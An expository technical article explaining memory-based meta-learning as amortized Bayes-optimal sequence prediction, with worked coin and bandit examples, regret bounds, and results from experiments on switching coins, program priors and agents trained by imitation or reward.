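# Memory-based meta-learning as amortized Bayes-optimal sequential prediction

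## Background: predicting a sequence when the task is unknown

Memory-based meta-learning trains a neural network on sequences from many different sources, so that the trained network can adapt to a new source just by reading its output, while its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, a DeepMind technical report first released in 2019, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2021) gave the method the theoretical account that later work builds on. They argue that, if training succeeds, such a network predicts as a Bayesian reasoner would, who assigns probabilities to many possible explanations of the data and revises them by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. In their account, this behavior results from how training samples its sequences, without anyone programming it into the network, and the same argument applies to agents that act as well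 as networks that only predict. They also claim, more broadly, that a slow learner can acquire a whole reasoning procedure.

### Tasks and log loss

Sequence prediction means assigning probabilities to the next symbol given the symbols so far. Ortega and colleagues introduce it by asking what follows 1, 2, 3, 4. Most people answer 5, but the polynomial $t^4-10t^3+35t^2-49t+24$ also gives 1, 2, 3, 4 at $t=1$ to $4$, and its next value is 29. Both rules fit the four numbers equally well, so anyone who prefers 5 is relying on a prior judgement that counting is a more likely rule than a fourth-degree polynomial.

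Let a task $\theta$ be one source of sequences, such as a coin with a particular bias. A task fixes the probability $P(x_t\mid\theta,x_{<t})$ of the next symbol $x_t$ given the past $x_{<t}$, and multiplying these probabilities along a sequence gives the probability $P(x_{1:t}\mid\theta)$ of the whole sequence. The task distribution $P(\theta)$ gives the probability of each task before any data arrive. It serves as the Bayesian prior, and it can also serve as a measure of simplicity, since an optimal code uses $-\log_2 P(\theta)$ bits to identify a task, so more probable tasks have shorter codes. Each sequence comes from a single task drawn at random from $P(\theta)$, and the predictor receives the symbols but not $\theta$.

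The usual score for a predictor $\pi$ is log loss, $-\log_2\pi(x_t\mid x_{<t})$, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of one bit, 0.8 gives 0.32 bits, and zero gives an infinite loss. Over a whole sequence the losses add up to $-\log_2\pi(x_{1:t})$. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) explain in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* that arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a lossless file compressor, and that the length of the compressed file in bits is the total log loss plus a small constant.

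Some of that loss is unavoidable. Even a predictor that knows a coin lands heads 80% of the time has an average log loss of 0.72 bits per flip. Regret is a predictor's log loss minus that of a predictor that knows the true task, so it measures only the loss due to not knowing the task.

### The Bayesian mixture

The Bayesian answer to an unknown task is to average over all of them. The Bayesian mixture gives each sequence the probability

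$$\pi^*(x_{1:t})=\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,P(x_{1:t}\mid\theta).$$

This looks like a static average, as if the predictor blended all the tasks once and then stuck with the blend. The catch is that the formula averages the probabilities of whole sequences. To get a forecast of the next symbol one has to divide the probability of the longer sequence by that of the shorter, $\pi^*(x_{1:t})/\pi^*(x_{<t})$, and the division brings in the past:

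$$\pi^*(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t\mid\theta,x_{<t}),\qquad P(\theta\mid x_{<t})=\frac{P(\theta)\,P(x_{<t}\mid\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}P(\theta')\,P(x_{<t}\mid\theta')}.$$

The forecast on the left is the posterior predictive distribution. It is still an average over tasks, but the weights are now posterior probabilities, which grow for tasks that made the observed past likely.

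Suppose a coin is chosen at random, with equal chances, from two coins whose probabilities of heads are 0.2 and 0.8. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same pair as a test case. Before the first flip, the forecast probability of heads is 0.5. If the coin then lands heads twice, the probability of that result is $0.2^2=0.04$ under the first coin and $0.8^2=0.64$ under the second, so the posterior probability of the second coin is $0.64/0.68\approx0.94$. The forecast probability of a third head is therefore $(0.64/0.68)\times0.8+(0.04/0.68)\times0.2\approx0.765$, whereas an average with fixed equal weights would still give 0.5.

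| Flips so far | Odds on the 0.8 coin | Its posterior probability | Forecast of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 : 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| H | 4 : 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| HH | 16 : 1 | 0.94 | 0.765 |
| HHH | 64 : 1 | 0.985 | 0.791 |
| HHT | 4 : 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

Every head multiplies the odds by four and every tail divides them by four. The order of the flips therefore doesn't matter, and a predictor only needs to remember the number of heads minus the number of tails. Statisticians call a summary that keeps everything needed to predict the future a sufficient statistic.

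### What it costs not to know the task

The mixture comes with a guarantee that takes two lines to prove. It is a sum of terms none of which is negative, so it is at least as large as any single one. Write $\theta^*$ for the true task. Then

$$\pi^*(x_{1:t})\;\ge\;P(\theta^*)\,P(x_{1:t}\mid\theta^*),$$

which Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, also state for mixtures of countably many tasks. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality, and rearranging gives

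$$-\log_2\pi^*(x_{1:t})+\log_2 P(x_{1:t}\mid\theta^*)\;\le\;-\log_2 P(\theta^*).$$

The left side is the mixture's total regret. For the two coins, the right side is $-\log_2 0.5$, or one bit, regardless of the sequence's length.

Ortega and colleagues print this inequality (divided by $t$) without the minus sign on the right, which must be a slip. The logarithm of a probability below one is negative, so in their version the mixture would predict every sequence better than the true task does. No predictor can do that on average over sequences that the true task generates. Their conclusion that regret per symbol shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ is correct once the sign is restored.

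Bayes' rule also gives the exact regret, which is $\log_2$ of the ratio of the true task's posterior probability to its prior. If the 0.8 coin is the true one, two heads bring the regret to $\log_2(0.941/0.5)=0.91$ bits. The first flip accounts for 0.68 of this and the second for 0.23; a third head would add only 0.07. Most of the regret builds up at the start, while it is still unclear which coin is being flipped. A static forecast of 0.5 adds an average of 0.28 bits of regret on every flip, so its expected regret passes one bit at the fourth flip and reaches 28 bits after a hundred.

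The derivation did not assume that $\theta^*$ generated the data. The bound requires no assumption about the distribution of the sequence and depends only on the prior weight (*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, 2026). With $N$ equally likely tasks, the bound is $\log_2 N$, which is just under 20 bits for a million tasks, so a very broad task distribution need not ruin a predictor. However broad the prior is, the bound is infinite for any task with prior probability zero, so Ortega and colleagues assume that the true source is among the tasks.

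Under that assumption, the mixture's forecasts converge with probability one to those of the true task, but the posterior doesn't always converge to the true task. For example, if two tasks give the same forecasts from some point on, further data can't separate them, though this hardly matters for prediction.

### Why exact inference is usually out of reach

Two coins need a sum of two terms. Some much larger families are just as easy. If the bias can be anything between 0 and 1, and the prior has a certain convenient shape, the forecast of heads after $n$ flips with $c$ heads is $(c+\tfrac12)/(n+1)$. Two counters are enough. (After two heads this gives 0.83, where the two-coin mixture gave 0.765: the same data with a different task distribution lead to a different forecast.)

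The bias may also change at unknown times. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) studies this case with sequences of 256 flips. A change may occur at each of the 255 gaps between flips, so there are $2^{255}$ possible patterns of changes, around $6\times10^{76}$, and the full mixture sums over all of them. For certain priors over the change points, there are algorithms that compute this sum efficiently. One of them covers all the patterns in time proportional to the square of the sequence's length. But these are special cases that took work to find, and a small change to the assumptions can make the problem intractable again.

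Solomonoff's universal predictor uses the broadest mixture, one over every possible computer program. No computer can evaluate this mixture, because doing so would require solving the halting problem, which means deciding for any program whether it ever stops.

To use these formulas, someone must also specify the tasks and their prior probabilities. This is trivial for coins, but nobody knows how to do it for English text or maze layouts.

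### Paying for inference in advance

Statisticians have long approximated the sum over all possible explanations by drawing random samples of them, but this is also slow. In *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013) observe that sampling methods tend to need many iterations to give reasonable answers, while people recognize a word or a face in a few hundred milliseconds. They suggest that a system facing many similar inference problems could do part of the work beforehand and share it among them, rather than solve each from scratch. They call this setting amortized inference, after the accounting practice of spreading one large cost over many years.

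Their own method took a model that runs from causes to observations and learned from samples to run it backwards. They used this learned inverse to propose moves for a conventional sampler, so a bad inverse would slow the sampler down but not bias its final answer. On a test network of 120 variables, with proposals that changed up to 20 variables at a time, the method did worse than ordinary sampling when it had little training and converged faster when it had more. As with amortization in general, the training is worthwhile only if there are enough later problems to use it on.

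Gershman and Goodman's *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2014) is often cited for the term, though they took it up a year after the earlier paper, which they credit with having addressed the problem. They added evidence from people. They told 146 volunteers about a hierarchy of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe. An officer defects with probability 0.7 if his superior does and 0.3 otherwise, and the volunteers judged who had defected. One of the harder questions contained an easier one as a step. Among volunteers who saw the easier question first, answers to it predicted answers to the harder one (a correlation of 0.28). There was no significant relation among those who saw it afterwards. A second experiment found that people also answered the harder question relatively faster when the easier one came first. The correlation is weak, but the dependence on order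 is what one would expect if people store inferences and reuse them.

In this experiment, amortizing meant keeping old answers and combining them. For neural networks, the relevant sense is closer to the 2013 one but goes further. Training does the computation for Bayesian inference once and produces a fixed function that turns any past sequence into a forecast. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) describe amortized estimation in much the same way in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, as computation done during training so that each new case needs only a single pass through a network.

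### Meta-learning, with and without memory

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, trains a system on many tasks so that it gets better at picking up new ones. For example, an agent that practises in thousands of different mazes can learn how to explore, rather than just the way out of one maze. A slow outer level of learning runs across tasks, and a fast inner level runs within each task. Varieties of meta-learning differ in what the outer level shapes, which can be the rule that updates the weights, a measure of similarity between examples, or the initial weights.

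The best-known method of the last sort is MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which Chelsea Finn and colleagues introduced in 2017. It searches for starting weights that a few steps of gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting weights in the direction that reduces the loss, can adapt to a new task. After seeing two heads from an unfamiliar coin, a MAML system computes how its loss on those flips depends on its weights, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The designers chose this inner learning rule, and the outer level only finds the starting weights. Ortega and colleagues distinguish memory-based meta-learning from MAML because MAML's inference step is built in and limited to a few gradient steps.

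In memory-based meta-learning, the weights change only during training. Each training round clears the network's memory, draws a task from the task distribution, generates a sequence from that task, and adjusts the weights to lower the log loss on the sequence. After training, the two heads enter as input and change the contents of the network's memory, and the next forecast depends on those contents. Li and Teng describe this as an outer process that updates parameters and an inner process that updates memory. The network therefore has to learn its own rule for adapting, which need not resemble gradient descent.

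A predictor needs memory to do this. Without it, the predictor must give the same forecast after two heads as after two tails, so its best forecast for the two coins is always 0.5. Genewein and colleagues (2023) prove more generally that if a task distribution contains two tasks whose forecasts continue to differ on average, no memoryless model, however large, approaches the mixture on all tasks.

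Three kinds of network with memory appear often in this literature. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with learned gates that control what the hidden state keeps and discards, which helps it retain information over long sequences. A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, keeps all recent symbols available and computes each forecast by attention, which uses learned weights to determine how much each earlier symbol contributes.

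## Why training on sampled tasks yields a Bayesian predictor

Ortega and colleagues write the training procedure as a short program, Algorithm 1. No line of it computes a posterior. For the coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8, it runs like this:

1. Set the network's memory to a fixed starting state.
2. Pick one of the two coins at random, without telling the network which.
3. Have the network forecast the next flip, then flip the coin and add the log loss of the forecast to a running total. Repeat to the end of the sequence.
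4. After a batch of such sequences, change the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the total, and start again.

Suppose the program picks the 0.8 coin, which lands heads, heads, tails, and a half-trained network gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3. The losses are 1, 0.74 and 1.74 bits, or 3.47 in total. The choice of coin affects the flips but isn't used to compute the loss, so the network can only improve by making better use of the flips. Resetting the network's memory between coins also matters, because otherwise it would start on a new coin with the old coin's flips still in memory.

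The Bayesian mixture would have lost 3.64 bits on the same three flips, slightly more than the half-trained network. This can happen because the mixture is best only on average over all the sequences that training could produce. The argument that training leads to the mixture uses two mathematical facts, one about the sampled data and one about log loss. It also assumes that some setting of the weights computes the mixture's forecasts and that training finds that setting.

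### The data already follow Bayes' rule

Suppose the program samples 10,000 sequences, half from each coin. On average they divide as follows.

| Coin | Sequences | Start with two heads | Of those, continue with heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5,000 | 200 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 5,000 | 3,200 | 2,560 |
| Both | 10,000 | 3,400 | 2,600 |

The network isn't told which row a sequence belongs to. About 3,400 sequences start with two heads, and the next flip is heads in about 2,600 of them, or 76.5%. This matches the posterior predictive probability of 0.765 from the background section, although no one applied Bayes' rule to get it. The 0.8 coin supplies 94% of the sequences that start with two heads because it produces that start more often, and 94% is also its posterior probability. Ortega and colleagues call data with this property Bayes-filtered. A network that learns how often each symbol follows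 each history therefore learns the Bayesian forecast.

The prior in this forecast is the distribution the sampler draws from. If the program picked the 0.8 coin nine times out of ten, the forecast after the same two heads would be 0.796. So someone still has to choose a task distribution, but they only need to sample from it, which is often much easier than writing down its probabilities.

A more serious difficulty is that counting only works for histories that recur. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, trained each of their networks on 64 million sequences of 256 symbols. By comparison, 26 coin flips have 67 million possible outcomes, and 256 flips have about $10^{77}$. Most long histories therefore occur once or never in training, so the network has no frequencies to copy and has to generalize from other histories. Bayes' rule holds exactly for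 the distribution that the sampler draws from, but that doesn't guarantee that a network will recover this distribution from a finite sample.

Ortega and colleagues also argue that something similar can happen without a sampler. A predictor with finitely many memory states that reads one endless stream from a single source must return to at least one of those states infinitely often. If we cut the stream at each return to that state, every piece starts from the same memory state, as it would after a reset, and the source's hidden state at the cut serves as the task. Continuing to train the predictor on a long stretch of its past is then, in effect, running Algorithm 1, with little control over what the predictor learns to adapt to. However, the pieces aren't independent draws, so this argument doesn't show that such a predictor becomes Bayesian.

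### The mixture has the lowest average loss

Write $\pi^*$ for the mixture and $\pi$ for any other predictor. Sequences sampled task first follow $\pi^*$, so the average extra loss of $\pi$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[-\log_2\pi(x_{1:n})+\log_2\pi^*(x_{1:n})\big]=\sum_{x_{1:n}}\pi^*(x_{1:n})\log_2\frac{\pi^*(x_{1:n})}{\pi(x_{1:n})}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)\;\ge\;0.$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the mixture to the predictor. By Gibbs' inequality, it is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The mixture's own loss doesn't depend on the network's weights, so lowering the network's average loss is the same as lowering this divergence.

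For example, over two flips, the mixture of the two coins gives HH and TT a probability of 0.34 each and HT and TH 0.16 each, while a predictor that always forecasts 0.5 gives every pair 0.25. The average log loss is 2 bits for the static predictor and 1.904 bits for the mixture. The difference of 0.096 bits is the KL divergence, and all of it comes from the second flip, since both predictors forecast 0.5 for the first.

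Real training stops short of perfect agreement between the predictor and the mixture. Li and Teng ask how much error a small remaining divergence of $\eta$ bits allows. They measure error as the squared difference between the predictor's probabilities and the true task's, summed over the whole sequence. Averaged over the task distribution, the imperfect predictor's error exceeds the mixture's by at most $(\ln 2)\,\eta$. For a single task with prior probability $w$, the bound on the predictor's error is of order $\log(1/w)+\eta/w$, and the second term can be very large when $w$ is small.

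They prove that this second term is unavoidable by constructing a bad predictor. For example, suppose a task always produces the same sequence, with an opening to which the mixture assigns probability one in a million. The bad predictor copies the mixture everywhere except after that opening, where its next 10,000 forecasts are 0.5. Each of these forecasts adds at most one bit of loss, but only in one sequence in a million, so the average loss rises by at most 0.01 bits. On the rare task, however, all 10,000 forecasts are blind guesses. A training loss close to the optimum is therefore good evidence about performance on common tasks but hardly any evidence about performance on rare ones. Their bounds imply that sampling an important rare family more often helps. If the family makes up a share $\lambda$ of the training sequences, its penalty falls to the order of $\eta/\lambda$.

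### Some setting of the weights must compute it

So far, $\pi$ could be any predictor. A network can compute only the functions that its design and size allow, and realizability is the condition that the mixture is one of them. A network without memory fails this condition, as noted in the background section. The proof by Genewein and colleagues (2023) can be applied to the two coins. As the flips accumulate, the mixture's forecast approaches 0.2 if the first coin is in use and 0.8 if the second is. A memoryless network may give a different forecast at every step, but at any given step its forecast is the same whichever coin produced the past, so it can't approach 0.2 for one coin and 0.8 for the other. The argument also covers networks that read only the last $k$ symbols, for any fixed $k$, though in practice one would expect a larger $k$ to give a better approximation.

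This shows that memory is necessary, but whether a particular network with memory is good enough depends on how much the memory has to hold.

### Memory as a state machine

A recurrent network computes its forecast $\pi_t$ and its new memory $m_t$ from the last symbol and the old memory, $(\pi_t,m_t)=f(x_{t-1},m_{t-1})$. This makes it a state machine, a set of states with a rule for moving between them as each symbol arrives. If the network predicts optimally, each state must be a sufficient statistic of the past.

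Consider a coin whose bias can be anything between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. After $n$ flips with $n_H$ heads, the optimal forecast of heads is $(n_H+1)/(n+2)$, so a predictor's state can be the pair of counts (heads, tails). The sequences HT and TH both lead to the state (1, 1), where the forecast is 0.5. Ten flips have 1,024 possible histories but lead to only 11 states. Together, the states for all numbers of flips form a lattice. For the two coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8, only the surplus of heads over tails matters, so the states form a line.

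Other tasks need more states. If each symbol depends on the previous $k$ symbols, the predictor has to count how often each symbol has followed each run of $k$ symbols. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) explains that, for a common family of priors, the optimal forecast comes from adding a constant to each count. In the worst case, every history needs its own state, so the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. How hard realizability is to achieve therefore depends on both the task distribution and the network.

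Ortega and colleagues trained an LSTM with 20 cells on the coin of unknown bias, using 1,000 batches of 100 sequences, each ten flips long. They plotted its memory states along the two directions of greatest variation, and the plot closely resembles the lattice, judged by eye. The task was easy, because there are only 1,024 possible sequences and the LSTM trained on 100,000. Most histories therefore came up many times, and a lookup table would have done nearly as well.

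Training did not guarantee the resemblance either, because log loss depends only on the forecasts. If HT and TH lead to two different memory states that give the same forecasts from then on, the loss is the same as if they led to one, so training does not force the two states to merge. Ortega and colleagues note that networks often end up with more states than they need, and that different random starting weights can produce different machines.

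Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, test the learned summary in another way. A forecast for a coin reveals only the average of the posterior over biases, and very different posteriors can have the same average. They therefore have a trained transformer continue a sequence many times by sampling from its own forecasts. The share of heads in each completed sequence acts as a sample from the transformer's implicit posterior, and starting from an empty sequence gives samples from its implicit prior. They trained the transformer on coins with uniformly distributed biases and gave it 32 flips, five of them heads. The samples closely followed the exact posterior, which centres on about 0.18, and the implicit prior was close to uniform. Since the method uses only the transformer's outputs, it can't be used to identify the computation that produces them,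 but it does rule out predictors that get the average right and the uncertainty wrong.

### Training must find those weights

Gradient descent may never reach a good setting of the weights, even if one exists. Ortega and colleagues assume that training reaches the minimum, which they call "a very strong assumption". Grau-Moya and colleagues call the assumptions of sufficient capacity and successful learning unrealistic, and say that convergence to the right distribution follows "tautologically" from them. The theory identifies the best predictor for a given task distribution, but does not establish whether a given training run will produce it.

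Li and Teng turn the assumption into a bound on the average excess squared error for sequences of a fixed length. The bound is the sum of three terms: the divergence of the best predictor the network could represent, the amount by which the training loss exceeds its minimum, and a term that shrinks exponentially with the number of training sequences. This decomposition is useful, but it doesn't determine how large the first two terms are for a real network, and the constants in the third depend on the task distribution and the sequence length.

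Experiments also give direct evidence that training can produce a predictor other than the one with the lowest training loss. Aswadi and colleagues repeat earlier experiments in which transformers train on a finite set of tasks drawn from a wider range. The predictor with the lowest training loss treats the tasks in this set as the only possible ones. When the set is large enough, the transformers instead predict as though any task in the wider range might come up, so they still look Bayesian, but with a different prior from the one used to sample the training tasks.

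### Coins that switch without warning

Checking whether networks reach the mixture requires tasks whose exact solution is known. Mikulik and colleagues (2020) made a first such comparison on simpler tasks, resetting the network's memory at the end of every episode. Genewein and colleagues (2023) used the harder 256-flip switching coins from the background section, where the predictor must infer from the flips alone whether a run of surprises is due to chance or a new bias.

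They drew the switching times from several distributions, two of which have an efficient exact predictor:

- **PTW (Partition Tree Weighting)** assumes a switch at the midpoint with probability one half. If there is one, the same rule applies to each half, and so on down. This gives four switches per sequence on average.
- **LIN** allows a switch anywhere. The probability of one after the $r$th flip of a segment is $1/(2r)$, so a bias that has lasted a long time is likely to last longer.

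The experiment used five kinds of network: a plain recurrent network (RNN), an LSTM, versions of both with an added stack (a last-in, first-out memory), and a transformer. Each kind was trained ten times from different random initial weights, and each trained network was tested on 10,000 new sequences. The score was cumulative regret against a predictor that is given every switch and every bias. This score is well chosen because the difference between a network's average regret and that of the exact Bayesian predictor estimates the KL divergence that, in theory, should go to zero.

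On LIN data, every network matched the exact predictor almost perfectly in every run. On PTW data, the best run of each kind of network came close to the optimum, except that the plain RNN had a slightly larger error. Typical runs varied more. When the switches came at regular intervals, the networks learned the timing and did as well as a predictor that learns each bias by counting and restarts at the known switch times. No exact predictor is available for comparison when segment lengths are drawn uniformly from 1 to 256, but networks trained on such data beat LIN.

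Networks trained on PTW or LIN data did worse on these random segments, as the theory predicts, because they had learned the wrong prior. The LIN-trained networks did almost exactly as badly as LIN. The PTW-trained networks were slightly more robust than PTW, but those that matched PTW more closely on PTW data seemed less robust. I think this is stronger evidence than the good scores. A network could predict well in many ways, but making the same mistakes as the exact predictor suggests that it learned the same prior.

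On sequences longer than those in training, up to 4,096 flips, every kind of network fell further behind PTW as length increased. The LSTM and its stack version declined least and the stack RNN most. Part of the decline comes from the test itself, because the most likely switching time in a sequence of 512 flips is flip 256, where the training sequences ended. But PTW's rule applies at any length, while the networks learned their rules only on the memory states that training produced, and longer sequences can lead to new ones.

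All of this concerns coins, for which we can compute the exact solution and check the learned predictor against it. Genewein and colleagues point out that real data have no tractable exact solution to compare with, which is also why we want a learned predictor.

### Programs as tasks

Grau-Moya and colleagues later used much broader task distributions, the first of which still has an exact predictor. Each task is a tree that determines, from the recent symbols in a binary sequence, how far back one must look to predict the next symbol, up to 24 places. An algorithm called Context Tree Weighting computes the mixture over all such trees. Across 6,000 sequences of 256 symbols, the largest transformer and the largest LSTM matched this algorithm, while smaller networks had higher regret, as one would expect if capacity was the obstacle. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the transformers failed and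 the LSTMs did best.

The second kind of task is a computer program. The researchers generated random programs in a tiny language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks on the outputs. If a suitable universal computer is fed random bits, a given program of $\ell$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so sampling programs amounts to sampling from Solomonoff's prior, cut off at a maximum length and running time. The researchers also prove that, under mild conditions, sampling programs unevenly still covers every computable pattern. Uneven sampling raised the yield of interesting programs in their language by a factor of 137.

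No exact predictor is available here, but an upper limit on the ideal loss can be computed from the prior probability of the program behind each sequence, after removing the program's redundant instructions. All the networks had a lower loss than this limit, even though it is computed from the true program, which the networks never see. The ideal mixture also has a lower loss than the limit, because it adds up the contributions of every program with the same output, but nobody knows how much lower. The result therefore shows that the networks learned a good deal about programs, but not how close they came to Solomonoff's predictor. Training on program outputs also made transformers slightly more accurate on a separate set of 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

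Mamba, a more recent design, has a fixed-size memory, like an LSTM, but updates it differently. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) compares it with small transformers on problems with exact posteriors and too many hypotheses to memorize. The transformers came within a fraction of a bit of the exact posterior on every problem, even on sequences well beyond the training length. This is closer than transformers came on the switching coins or the trees. Mamba did very well at tracking a hidden state that changes over time, and its internal representations formed five clusters, one for each hidden state, which is broadly consistent with the state-machine account. It struggled on problems that required looking up an arbitrary earlier item, which a transformer can do by attending to the item directly.

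## Extending the argument to agents that act

A predictor's forecasts don't affect the sequence it predicts, so the sampler in Algorithm 1 produces the right training data from the start. An agent's observations, however, depend on its actions. For example, an agent that always turns left in a maze never sees the corridors on the right. An agent's training sequences should ideally come from the optimal policy (a policy is a rule that turns the past into probabilities for the next action), but nobody has that policy until training is over.

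Ortega and colleagues therefore train the network to adapt to sampled tasks, as before, while gradually improving the policy that generates the sequences. They give two templates for this. Algorithm 2 requires an expert for every task and produces an agent that uses Thompson sampling, which means drawing one task at random from the posterior and acting as if it were the true one. Algorithm 3 requires only a reward and is meant to produce the Bayes-optimal policy.

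### A safe arm and a risky arm

In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, an agent chooses among several arms with unknown payoffs. Suppose there are two arms and two rounds. The safe arm always pays 0.6. The risky arm pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, with equal odds.

| Strategy | Total if risky pays 1 | Total if risky pays 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who knows the task | 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
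| Bayes-optimal agent | 2 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Thompson sampling | 1.7 | 0.75 | 1.225 |
| Always safe | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The Bayes-optimal agent tries the risky arm first. This gives up 0.1 on average in the first round, but it reveals the arm's reward, so the agent gets either 1 or 0.6 in the second round, an average of 0.8.

Thompson sampling pulls the risky arm first only half the time. When it does, its expected total is also 1.3. Otherwise it earns 0.6, learns nothing, and draws a task again in the second round, for an expected total of 0.6 + 0.55 = 1.15. It often fails to explore in the first round, when the information would be useful, and sometimes explores in the last round, when there are no later choices to improve. Both mistakes matter less in longer games, because Thompson sampling takes two rounds on average to try the risky arm, and one pull shows whether that arm is better.

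Because it maximizes only its average payoff, the Bayes-optimal agent ends up with 0.6 half the time, although playing safe would guarantee 1.2. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes such agents as neutral towards both risk and ambiguity, and changes the training procedure to make agents sensitive to both. Ortega and colleagues had suggested making agents sensitive to risk by letting the task distribution depend on how well the agent is doing.

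### Algorithm 2: imitating an expert who knows the task

Each episode of Algorithm 2 draws a task $\theta$ and hides it from the agent. At each step the agent produces action probabilities $\pi_t$, samples its action from them, and observes the result. An expert who knows the task then supplies the probabilities with which it would have acted at that point, and the loss is

$$\ell_t=-\sum_a P(a\mid\theta,\text{past})\,\log\pi_t(a).$$

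The loss is again log loss, with the expert's action in place of the next symbol. The policy with the lowest average loss is therefore the posterior average of the experts' policies. Sampling an action from that average is the same as drawing a task from the posterior and then sampling an action from that task's expert policy, which is Thompson sampling.

In the two-arm problem, the expert picks the risky arm in half the tasks, so the agent learns to pick it half the time. It can't learn to always try the risky arm first, because the expert never needs to explore. An agent that samples a new task from its posterior at every step may also keep switching plans, for example by walking back and forth between two corridors. Ortega and colleagues suggest updating the posterior less often in such cases, perhaps only after a whole episode.

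### Why the agent's own actions are not evidence

A seemingly simpler approach is to train a sequence predictor on recordings of experts at work. In 10,000 recordings of the two-arm problem, the expert chooses the risky arm in about 5,000, and the arm pays 1 in all of those. A network trained on these recordings correctly learns that when an expert pulls the risky arm, the arm is good.

The network goes wrong when it acts by sampling from its own forecasts. Half the time it picks the risky arm at random, then forecasts a reward of 1 with certainty, as if an informed expert had made the choice, although the true probability is still one half. If it picks the safe arm, it treats that choice as proof that the risky arm is bad and never tries it. If the risky arm gives a reward of 0, the resulting history never occurred in the recordings, so training hasn't determined what the network does next.

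Algorithm 2 avoids this because the agent, which doesn't know the task, generates the actions in the training data. Of 5,000 episodes in which it tries the risky arm first, the arm is good in only about 2,500. An action set without regard to the hidden task is called an intervention, written $do(a)$. After an intervention $a$ and an observation $o$, the correct posterior is

$$P(\theta\mid do(a),o)\propto P(o\mid\theta,a)\,P(\theta).$$

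Treating the action itself as evidence would multiply the right side by $P(a\mid\theta)$, the probability that the expert would have chosen $a$. This factor belongs in the update only if the expert did choose $a$. Without it, the agent can still learn from the action's effects.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a five-armed bandit to show that the damage can be serious even when the observations are informative. The best arm gives a reward with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. A noisy expert picks the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. If an imitator pulls arm 3 and gets no reward, it should divide the odds that arm 3 is the best, against any other arm, by three. But an imitator that counts its own pull as evidence also multiplies these odds by six, so they end up twice as high as before the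 pull.

The researchers ran each version three times for twenty rounds. The version that counted its own actions as evidence settled on a wrong arm in two of its three runs. In one, it pulled arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds, although only five of its pulls gave a reward. The version that treated its actions as interventions ended up mostly pulling the best arm in all three runs. Six runs are only an illustration, but the factor of six explains the pattern.

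*Shaking the foundations* extends the point to language models, where the model's words are actions and the user's words are observations. Its example is a fast-food chatbot that says the menu is cheeseburgers, accepts a customer's correction that it is tacos, and then says it is cheeseburgers again. According to the paper, the model has treated its own earlier sentence as evidence about the menu. The problem disappears if the observations make the hidden task obvious, because the action then adds no information.

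Their training scheme is close to Algorithm 2. They call it counterfactual teaching, since the loss depends on the action the expert would have taken, which is discarded after scoring. The scheme needs an expert available during training. If the agent departs from a recorded action, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next, and another recording that begins with the agent's action may come from a different task. Collecting more recordings doesn't help. In 2021 the researchers regarded learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

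### Algorithm 3: learning from reward

Algorithm 3 does without experts. At each step the network outputs an action value $q_t(a)$ for every action, which estimates the total reward from that step onwards. The loss compares the value of the chosen action with the reward $r_t$ plus the value of the next action:

$$\ell_t=\big(r_t+q_{t+1}(a_{t+1})-q_t(a_t)\big)^2.$$

Training holds $r_t+q_{t+1}(a_{t+1})$ fixed and adjusts only $q_t(a_t)$, so information about rewards travels backwards from later steps to earlier ones. The agent picks actions with probabilities proportional to $\exp(\beta q_t(a))$. At $\beta=0$ it acts uniformly at random, and as training proceeds $\beta$ rises until the agent almost always takes the action with the highest value. Ortega and colleagues call this increase in $\beta$ annealing.

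The two-arm problem shows why the cooling has to be slow. While the agent acts at random, its second pull makes no use of what it learned from the first, so pulling the risky arm first is worth only 1.05 and pulling the safe arm first is worth 1.15. The risky arm becomes the better first choice only when $\beta$ passes about 1.7. As $\beta$ grows further, the values approach 1.3 for the risky arm and 1.2 for the safe arm. If $\beta$ jumped to a very large number once the network had learned the values for random play, the agent would always pull the safe arm first and would get no new experience with which to correct the value of the risky arm.

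Algorithm 3, like Algorithm 1, requires realizability and successful training, but its policy must also keep trying actions long enough to learn their values. Ortega and colleagues say that people usually find good cooling schedules by experiment, and that other reinforcement learning methods can replace action values.

### Comparing trained agents with exact ones

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) reported the first systematic test, using 14 kinds of task with known solutions. Ten involved predicting coin flips, three-way outcomes, or numbers drawn from exponential or normal distributions. The other four were two-armed bandits, two with win-or-lose rewards and two with normally distributed rewards. Every episode lasted 20 steps.

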